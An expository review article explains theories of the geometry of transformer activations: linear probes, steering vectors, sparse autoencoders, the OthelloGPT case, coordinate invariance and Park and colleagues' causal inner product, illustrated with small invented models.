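# Theories of the geometry of transformer activations and how to test them

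## What is the geometry of a transformer's activations?

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. Given some text, such a model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To do this, it first computes many intermediate vectors (ordered lists of numbers), each usually thousands of numbers long. Researchers call the vector computed at one layer and one position in the text an activation.

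Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, an activation made up of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but it still has lengths and angles. The geometry of activations is the arrangement of these points, which is far from random. When researchers run a model on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether they are about a man or a woman, the points often shift in roughly the same direction. The points for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Several mathematical theories address which shapes arise and why, and some also predict how the output changes when someone deliberately moves a point.

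### One prompt, from text to probabilities

The prompt "He is the" might continue with "king" or, less probably, "queen". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. (Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model used in many of the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.) The model then looks up each token's vector in a table, which gives three vectors, one per position.

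Next come the layers. A layer is one round of computation, and it has two parts. The attention part carries information between positions: at the position of "the" it can bring in something from the position of "He". The feed-forward part treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector it started from. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions (leaving aside a rescaling step before each part):

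x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream. This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream at any depth as the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a three-token prompt gives 96 activations of 4,096 numbers each, even counting only the vector at the end of each layer.

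Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position's vector can depend on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that position. Let λ be the final vector there. A second table holds a vector γ for each token in the vocabulary, with as many entries as λ. The model takes the dot product of λ with each γ by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This dot product is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

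P(y|x) = exp(λ(x)·γ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)·γ_y′)

x is now the whole prompt, and y is a candidate next token. Since the denominator is the same for every token, people usually shorten this to P(y|x) ∝ exp(λ·γ_y). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses these letters, as does later work such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). In this literature, λ is the "embedding vector" of the context and γ is the "unembedding vector" of the token.

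We can illustrate the equation with an invented model that has a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers instead of thousands. For the prompt "He is the", the model computes λ = (−1, 2).

| Token | γ | Logit | Probability | Probability after adding (2, 0) to λ | Probability after adding (2, −1) to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, 1) | 3 | 88% | 12% | 11% |
| queen | (1, 1) | 1 | 12% | 88% | 84% |
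| table | (0, −1) | −2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4% |

The last two columns come up again below. For now, consider only how "queen" compares with "king". The log-odds of two outcomes is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and when one takes that ratio the softmax denominators cancel:

log [P(queen|x) / P(king|x)] = λ·γ_queen − λ·γ_king = λ·(γ_queen − γ_king)

In the invented model, γ_queen − γ_king is (2, 0) and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is −2, so "king" is about seven times as probable. The relative probability of any two tokens depends on λ only through its dot product with one fixed vector, the difference between their γ vectors, so the design gives the output a kind of linear geometry. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because their activations pass through non-linear computation before reaching the output.

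### Words for shapes and distances

A direction is a vector with its length ignored, so (2, 0) and (5, 0) have the same direction. A subspace is all the vectors you can make by scaling and adding a set of vectors. One nonzero vector gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane unless they lie on the same line.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). In the invented model, λ has a cosine of 0.95 with the vector for "king" and 0.32 with the vector for "queen".

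Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, the first principal component is the cigar's long axis. Most pictures of activations plot only the first two or three components, so they don't show variation in other directions.

Each activation is a list of numbers, but it is more useful to talk about directions because the individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would produce a model with identical behaviour. The rotation would change the numbers in each list but preserve the angles between vectors.

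Another difficulty is that two pairs of activations can be the same distance apart while their predictions differ by very different amounts. The difference between predictions is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability distributions P and Q, this is the sum over all tokens of P(y)·log[P(y)/Q(y)], and it equals zero only if the distributions are identical. In the invented model, adding (2, 0) to λ swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen", which is a KL divergence of about 1.5. If λ had instead started at (−5, 2), where "king" has more than 99.9% of the probability, the same step would leave "king" above 99%, for a divergence of about 0.003.

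### Tools for reading and changing activations

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that researchers try to read from activations or change in them. The standard tool for reading features is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations from labelled texts, such as French and English ones, and fits a vector w and a number b so that w·(activation) + b predicts the label. Probes can also predict quantities. One well-known pair predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. A known weakness of probes is that they can pick up other properties that correlate with the label in the data. Park and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the French texts are mostly about men, so a probe for French could pick up maleness along with the language.

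A difference-of-means vector needs even less fitting. Subtracting the average activation over, say, a hundred dishonest answers from the average over a hundred honest ones gives a candidate direction for honesty.

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs in order to change its output. The simplest method is to add a vector, often a difference of means multiplied by a chosen strength. The last two columns of the table above show a small example. Adding (2, 0) or (2, −1) makes "queen" about seven times as probable as "king", but adding (2, −1) also raises the probability of the irrelevant token "table" from 0.6% to 4%. This is an off-target effect, a change in the output that the steering was not meant to cause. With thousands of dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens, there are many ways to get the intended change, and their off-target effects differ.

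Unlike probes and differences of means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require someone to name the feature first. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. The best-known example is a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

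### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea that concepts have directions is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent network, an earlier type of language model, on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words in the same relation had learned vectors that differed by nearly the same amount and direction. "Apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to "queen". To measure this, they wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" They answered each question "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. Their best vectors got almost 40% right, compared with a small fraction of a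 percent for guessing, although the network had not been trained to solve analogies.

From the start, how general this seemed depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. The larger test comes from *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) and has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors and ran them on both tests, scoring 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on theirs. One reason for the gap is that more than half of the older test's semantic questions were about countries and their capitals. With a different type of word vector, they got up to 79% on capitals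 and 0% on animals and their shelters (such as fox and den). The scoring rule was also lenient, since it barred the three words in the question from being the answer.

The modern form of the idea dates from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described neural networks as representing features of the input as "directions in activation space" and called this the "linear representation hypothesis" (LRH). If two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is a₁W₁ + a₂W₂. Only the step from the features to the activation has to be linear. The features themselves can be non-linear functions of the input. Whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, is presumably a complicated function of its words. Part of their argument was that layers begin by multiplying by a matrix, so a neuron in the next layer can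 pick out a feature that has its own direction in a single step, while a feature stored non-linearly would take more than one.

The phrase caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use it and found 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Their total of 612 includes three older papers, from 1976, 2001 and 2007, that used the phrase to mean something else (the 1976 one was about people imagining numbers along a line). The counts leave out earlier work on linear structure, such as the 2013 word vectors. They are also a poor guide to how much the hypothesis was tested, because a substantial fraction of the papers use it mainly to justify probes, SAEs or steering vectors. Theorists have used the hypothesis less, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) attributes partly to the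 lack of a formal definition. Several rival definitions now exist, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the LRH as a family of hypotheses.

### Why a theory is wanted

Probing and steering often work, which is the main reason so many people use them. But nobody can yet use a theory of how models represent things to predict when either method will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes steering as "not uniformly reliable" across concepts, prompts and layers, and a steering strength that suits one input can be too weak or too strong for another, according to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026).

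Some measurements partly predict how well steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a score for how accessible a concept is to a linear readout had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success, across five models and a controlled set of concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual differences averaged into a difference-of-means vector point the same way. But someone has to measure the score first, on the model in question or a similar one, and measuring a high score does not explain why it is high. Lee and colleagues say it is an open problem why a feature is represented linearly in one model, layer and dataset but not in another. This gap matters if one accepts the definition of understanding in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,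 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which requires knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it.

Researchers have proposed five kinds of theory to explain the geometry of a transformer's activations. Formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis start from the softmax equation and derive which directions should correspond to concepts, and which of those directions should count as perpendicular. Information geometry measures the distance between two activations by how much their output probabilities differ. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Theories based on text statistics attribute lines, circles and curves in the activations to regularities in the training data, such as how often particular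 words occur together. Belief-state geometry treats text as the output of a source with hidden states, and predicts that activations encode the probabilities of those states given the text so far.

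## What must a theory of activation geometry state before it can be tested?

People use "features are linear" to mean several claims, and an experiment can refute one without refuting the others. The claims differ in how many features they cover, whether they concern reading a feature or changing it, and which geometric facts are considered real.

### All features, or some of them?

Smith's (2024) essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, every feature a network uses has its own direction; in the weak version, some features do. Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak version but that the strong one was speculative, because finding many linear features reveals little about the remaining ones. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title would have been better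 with "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

A single counterexample refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues list several. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, so they need more than one direction. A defender can still rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature, which Smith describes as common.

The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute, because one linear feature in one model makes it true and finding nonlinear features can't make it false. But researchers cite it as a reason to expect the next feature to be linear too, which doesn't follow. Even two features with the same name can differ. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" meant word pairs such as "king" and "queen" in one study and gender bias in sentences about nurses in another. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers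 have tested.

The strong version can be stated precisely enough to fail. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from one postulate:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for a text x, the columns of A are the feature directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. At most K entries of z(x) are nonzero, and A must map different lists of this kind to vectors far enough apart that f(x) determines z(x). Peng and colleagues prove that if the texts combine features in enough different ways, no other set of directions can describe the same vectors exactly with fewer active features per text. Under the same condition, any set with fewer directions needs at least twice as many active features for some texts.

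Peng and colleagues then derive that as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets larger, it should pick up the most common features first and keep them. This contradicts a common view that SAE features are unstable and split into narrower ones as the SAE grows. In the experiments, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 directions. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return in a still larger SAE, and the experiments found instances of this.

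These predictions could have turned out false, but two things limit the result. Both models were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search, so the experiments don't cover the intermediate layers of a chatbot. The theory also predicts that "many" features will match but gives no number, so it is unclear how far below 70% the result would have to be to count as a failure.

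### Can a probe read it, and does the model use it?

Lee and colleagues instead propose making claims about one feature at a time. Anyone who calls a feature linear should name the model, layer, feature and data, and state whether they mean that the feature can be read from the activations (formation) or that the model relies on it to produce its output (use).

Let h(x) be the activation at the chosen layer for an input x, and let y(x) be the true value of the feature. Let ℓ be a loss, which scores how wrong a prediction is, and let ε be the largest average loss that the researcher will accept. The feature meets the formation condition on the data D if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

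E_{x∼D} [ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

In words, some linear probe predicts the feature with an average error of at most ε. If the feature is a category and each mistake counts as an error of 1, the left-hand side is one minus the probe's accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires the probe to be right at least 95% of the time.

The use condition applies to features that have passed the formation condition. The researcher chooses an intervention I, such as I(h) = h + αv for a steering vector v and a strength α, and replaces the activation while the model runs:

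h(x) → I(h(x)), which should change the output from what fits y(x) to what fits a new value y′

The model uses the feature if its output changes as it would if the feature had really changed. For example, if the feature is the gender of the person described, changing it from male to female should shift probability from "king" to "queen".

This is much better than "some features are linear", but it leaves choices open. A probe with 90% accuracy passes at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.05, so researchers must fix ε before they see the result. The use condition has no ε. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, fills this gap with a "steerability risk", a measure of how closely steering reproduces the true effect of changing the feature. It also adds a test between formation and use, in which researchers change the inputs and apply the same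 probe without refitting it. This can expose a probe that has picked up a correlated property, such as one that locates red mugs instead of the robot's target because the target was a red mug in every training example.

### The Othello example

Whether a representation looks linear can depend on the choice of feature, as a small model of the board game Othello shows. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and capturing each other's discs. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. An earlier team had recovered the state of the board from its activations with non-linear probes. Linear probes did much worse, so they concluded that the representation was non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised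 Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 34–37% |

The labels may have mattered because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let p be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and p but can't multiply them, so a model could store both linearly and a linear probe for "black" could still fail to tell black discs from white ones. Such a probe could still identify empty squares. About half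 of the squares are empty on average over a whole game, so a probe that identified those and guessed the colours of the rest would score roughly 75%, close to the best result in the first row.

The choice of data matters for the same reason. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing. If researchers had tested only those positions, a linear probe for "black" would have done as well as one for "mine", and they would have had no reason to suspect a non-linear representation.

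Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added probe directions to the residual stream at every layer to change the owner of one square, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it. So "mine or yours" passes both tests in this model. The model may not always compute its moves from the full board, though, because late in the game the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the full board did.

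### When reading and steering come apart

A feature can be readable from a model's activations without offering a way to change its output. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards the right answer on 1,273 questions, but accuracy barely changed. Steering did work in a check on a different behaviour, refusal, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.

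According to Liu, steering did not work because the failure direction is entangled with directions the model needs to answer the questions at all. About 88% of the failure direction lay along a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, and steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. But the probe result was weak to begin with. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, and the probe detected only 34% of the failures. This feature fails the formation test at any demanding value of ε, which makes the failure of steering less surprising.

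*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, on six models. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on prompts with worked examples of the task and on prompts without them. To check whether the right answer was already readable, Nadaf applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, although this readout stayed below a similar threshold at every layer. The reverse happened in only three. A non-linear probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases, but no decoder that Nadaf tried worked in the other five.

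The two tests targeted different features, so they don't show that a model can use a feature that isn't there to be read. The readout tested for the answer ("cold"), whereas the steering vector probably supplied the task ("give the opposite"). Nadaf also thinks that the vectors carry instructions rather than answers. To show use without formation, one would have to run both tests on the same feature.

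Tests of use also need a limit on the maps that researchers may employ. To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers often choose a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through that map, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Requiring the map to be linear is one way to keep the test from passing every algorithm, but the test then assumes something about how models store information.

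### Which changes of coordinates leave the claim true?

Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Statements about activations can depend on the choice of coordinates in the same way. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it names the changes of coordinates under which it stays true. (A group, in mathematics, is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone.)

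Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. A displacement v, such as a difference of means, is a difference between activations, so the shift cancels and v becomes Av. A probe vector w must change differently to keep giving the same readings. The new vector w′ must satisfy w′·(Av) = w·v for every v, so w′ must be A^-T w, where A^-T is the transpose of the inverse of A. The probe's constant b changes to cancel the shift.

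Take A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and let v = w = (1, 1).

| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | v = (1, 1) | Av = (2, 1) |
| Probe | w = (1, 1) | A^-T w = (½, 1) |
| Readout (dot product) | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.8 |

In the new coordinates, the probe still responds to the displacement by exactly 2, but the probe and the steering vector no longer point in the same direction.

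This matters because people often use probe vectors as steering vectors. Someone working in the old coordinates would add (1, 1) to the activation. Someone working in the new coordinates would add (½, 1), which is the same displacement as (¼, 1) in the old ones. Turning a probe into a displacement therefore requires a choice of inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The causal inner product is one proposed choice for the last layer.

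Even in a single set of coordinates, the best probe for a feature need not point along the feature's own direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show that for a linear probe to work, its vector must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, although the feature directions can be far from perpendicular to each other. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) measures "cat" without interference from "happy", because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, yet it points 45 degrees away from the "cat" direction.

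Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that they survive:

| Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible A and any shift | Linear readouts, parallel lines, the dimension of a subspace, how subspaces intersect |
| Similarity: rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shift | Also angles and cosines between displacements, leading principal components, nearest neighbours |
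| Isometry: rotation, reflection and shift | Also lengths, distances, the size of a steering step, an SAE's reconstruction error |

A claim is stronger if it stays true under more changes of coordinates. "A linear probe can read this feature" stays true under every affine change, while "these two features are perpendicular" stays true only under similarities. A shift leaves the cosines between displacements unchanged, but it changes the cosines between raw activations unless one subtracts the average activation first.

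Yao and colleagues want researchers to state four things: the allowed changes, the kind of object (a displacement, a probe, a line or a subspace), the procedure that produces it, and the property claimed for it. The procedure matters because two methods can produce the same kind of object but respond differently to the same change. For example, a difference of means and a first principal component can both define a line. Stretching one axis also stretches the difference of means, which still defines the same line. But the first principal component can switch to a different line, because stretching can change which direction has the most variance.

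The object can also change halfway through a study. Yao and colleagues cite the example of Arditi and colleagues, who traced a model's refusals to a single direction. Arditi and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector to activations, an intervention whose result depends on the vector's length. Separately, they removed each activation's component along that vector, which gives the same result whatever the vector's length. Both interventions worked, but the first tests a claim about a displacement and the second tests a claim about a line, so neither is direct evidence for the other claim.

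### Why angles between attention keys are not part of the function

Researchers can't always choose the allowed changes of coordinates freely, because the architecture makes some sets of coordinates interchangeable. The clearest case is in attention, which consists of several units called heads. At each position, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and by another matrix W_K to get a key k. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how strongly the head draws information from the second position.

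Now multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix Λ, and W_K by Λ^-T. Every query becomes Λq and every key becomes Λ^-T k, but

(Λq)·(Λ^-T k) = q·k

so every attention score is unchanged, and so is everything the model computes from it. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same result for heads whose queries and keys also include constant terms. The angles between keys do change, however. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve the first coordinate of every query, the scores stay the same but the keys become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function with different angles between their keys, so those angles can't be properties of the function.

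Many models also rotate their queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, a method called rotary position embedding. This rules out most choices of Λ, but it still lets each pair of coordinates that rotates together have its own scale, which is enough to change cosines. The consequences can be practical. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to the cosines between them, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they suggest a distance without this problem:

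d(k₁, k₂)² = E[ (q·(k₁ − k₂))² ]

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, taken over the queries that actually occur.

The residual stream has less freedom. Many transformers rescale it with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Stretching one axis generally changes the root mean square, but rotating the vector doesn't. *ARO* (2026) explains that such a model therefore behaves identically if you rotate the whole stream and its matrices together. Rotations preserve cosines, so the argument against cosines between keys doesn't carry over to the residual stream.

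### We only have one trained model

One objection is that the angles in a trained model's weights are facts about that model, even if an equivalent network has different ones. Anyone steering Llama 2 will be working with those particular weights. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that such an angle is a fact about those weights and the procedure that produced them. Before presenting it as more general, researchers should show that it stays stable across random seeds and training runs, which they rarely do.

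The reply seems right, but only repeated training can show how often the angles would vary. Training favours some equivalent networks over others. A penalty on large weights, for example, favours some choices of Λ, so the same angles could appear in run after run even though the function doesn't require them.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier theorem about the last layer of two models that give identical next-token probabilities and have vectors with the same number of dimensions. If each model's context vectors λ span its whole space, and so do the differences between its token vectors γ, then an invertible linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's. Such a map keeps parallel lines parallel, but it can change angles. The paper uses this result to show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in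 all models with the same probabilities or in none of them. Two real training runs don't produce identical probabilities, so these results describe an ideal case.

### What a full account would have to predict

For a named model and a named set of data, a complete theory of activation geometry would predict:

- Which features a linear probe can read, and at which layers. The theorems that start from the softmax equation cover only the last layer, but probes and steering often work best in the middle. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which both worked best at layer 15 of 28.
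- The dimension and shape of each feature, such as a line, a plane or a circle.
- The distances and angles between activations, in a metric that the theory names in advance and gives a reason for choosing.
- The change in the output probabilities when someone adds a given displacement at a given layer. At the last layer this is easy, because adding δ to λ raises the logit of token y by exactly δ·γ_y. Earlier layers have no comparably simple formula.
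- The off-target effects of that displacement, including their size.
- The cases in which steering will fail, especially for features that a probe reads well.
- What stays the same after retraining with a new random seed, different data or a different number of dimensions.

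## What geometry does the output layer fix?

At the last layer, the next-token probabilities depend only on dot products between the context vector λ and the token vectors γ. Park and colleagues built a theory of concepts on this fact. Their theorems connect three things people had meant by calling a concept "linear": pairs of words differing in the concept differ by roughly the same vector, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector changes it.

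### From word pairs to a probe

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that the context influences, that influences the next word, and that can change in isolation. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for male⇒female include "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't switch to both French and Russian at once.

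An invented model with these four tokens and two dimensions is enough to follow the whole theory:

| Token | γ |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (2, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (3, 1) |

In the invented model, going from "king" to "queen" adds (2, 0), and so does going from "roi" to "reine". Going from "king" to "roi" or from "queen" to "reine" adds (1, 1). Park and colleagues call a vector γ̄_W a concept's unembedding representation if the differences for all of the concept's word pairs are positive multiples of it. Here that vector is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language.

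The link to probing takes one line. Write Y(0) and Y(1) for the two words of a pair. By the log-odds formula for two tokens,

log [P(Y(1)|x) / P(Y(0)|x)] = λ(x)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ(x)·γ̄_W

where α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. The vector γ̄_W is therefore a linear probe for the concept, and nobody has to fit it to labelled texts. It also can't pick up accidental correlations in such texts, as a fitted probe can.

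### A different vector for steering

The probe vector can be a poor steering vector. In the invented model, adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, so the output becomes more French.

To define a better vector, Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts should give different probabilities for the concept W, but the same probabilities for every separable concept Z once W is known. If the differences between the context vectors of all such pairs share one direction, λ̄_W, that direction is the embedding representation of W. It follows from the probing result that

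λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

For gender in the invented model, only (1, −1) and its positive multiples satisfy both conditions. For language, the answer is (0, 1).

Adding c λ̄_W to the context changes the log-odds of a word pair by c α times the dot product of λ̄_W with that pair's concept direction. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise linearly with c, while those of "roi" over "king" don't change. This guarantee covers only separable concepts that have word pairs. It doesn't cover the rest of the vocabulary, which a later method, dual steering, tries to disturb as little as possible.

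### Training leaves the angles open

In the invented model, the directions for gender and language are 45 degrees apart. We could change that angle without changing a single probability. Let A be any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector, and replace the model's vectors as follows:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β

λ(x) → A^-T λ(x)

The new dot product is

(A^-T λ)·(Aγ + β) = λ·γ + (A^-T λ)·β

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. If A doubles the first coordinate, the gender direction becomes (2, 0), the language direction becomes (2, 1), and the angle between them shrinks from 45 to 27 degrees. The training objective depends on λ and γ only through the probabilities, so it has the same value at either angle. Anyone who wants to interpret angles between concepts needs some other reason to prefer one inner product.

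### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues chose an inner product on semantic grounds. They wanted concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular, and they call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. It has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

This choice links the probe to the steering vector, because λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W up to length. The ordinary dot product of Mγ̄_W with γ̄_W is positive, and its dot product with γ̄_Z is zero for every separable concept Z. These two conditions define the steering direction, but they determine it uniquely only if the directions for W and its separable concepts together span the space. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, that requires 4,095 other concepts, far more than anyone has collected.

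Nor could anyone find M by listing that many concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that if you draw a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, the values λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ should be uncorrelated across tokens. The inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors then meets the requirement:

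M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

This works exactly for the four invented tokens. Their covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse, M, has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying by M turns the gender probe (1, 0) into (1, −1) and the language probe (1, 1) into (0, 4), which are the steering directions found above.

Measuring ordinary angles after a change of coordinates gives the same result. This change, called whitening, subtracts the average token vector and then multiplies by Cov(γ)^(-1/2), so that the tokens vary equally in every direction. It turns the slanted parallelogram of the four tokens into a square. In the new coordinates, each concept's probe and steering vector point the same way.

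However, the estimated angle between gender and language depends on this assumption. If we delete "reine" from the vocabulary, the only French word left is male, and the angle drops from 90 degrees to 60. Real vocabularies have gaps like this. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so there is no γ for the whole word.

Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't single out one inner product. Making d concepts perpendicular to one another doesn't fix their scales, so d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for preferring this choice. Separable concepts among the d concepts are perpendicular under every choice, but other angles can change.

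### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Seventeen concern the form of a word, such as its tense or capitalisation. The rest include male⇒female, country⇒capital and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For each pair, they checked whether its difference pointed the same way as the average difference of the concept's other pairs. The differences aligned much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs for every concept except thing⇒part ("bus" and "seats").

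Most of the 27 directions were close to perpendicular under the estimated causal inner product. Most exceptions were pairs of related concepts. For example, English⇒French overlapped with French⇒German but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. Part of that overlap arises because French appears in both differences. Even if the vectors for English, French and German were perpendicular and equal in length, French − English and German − French would have a cosine of −0.5.

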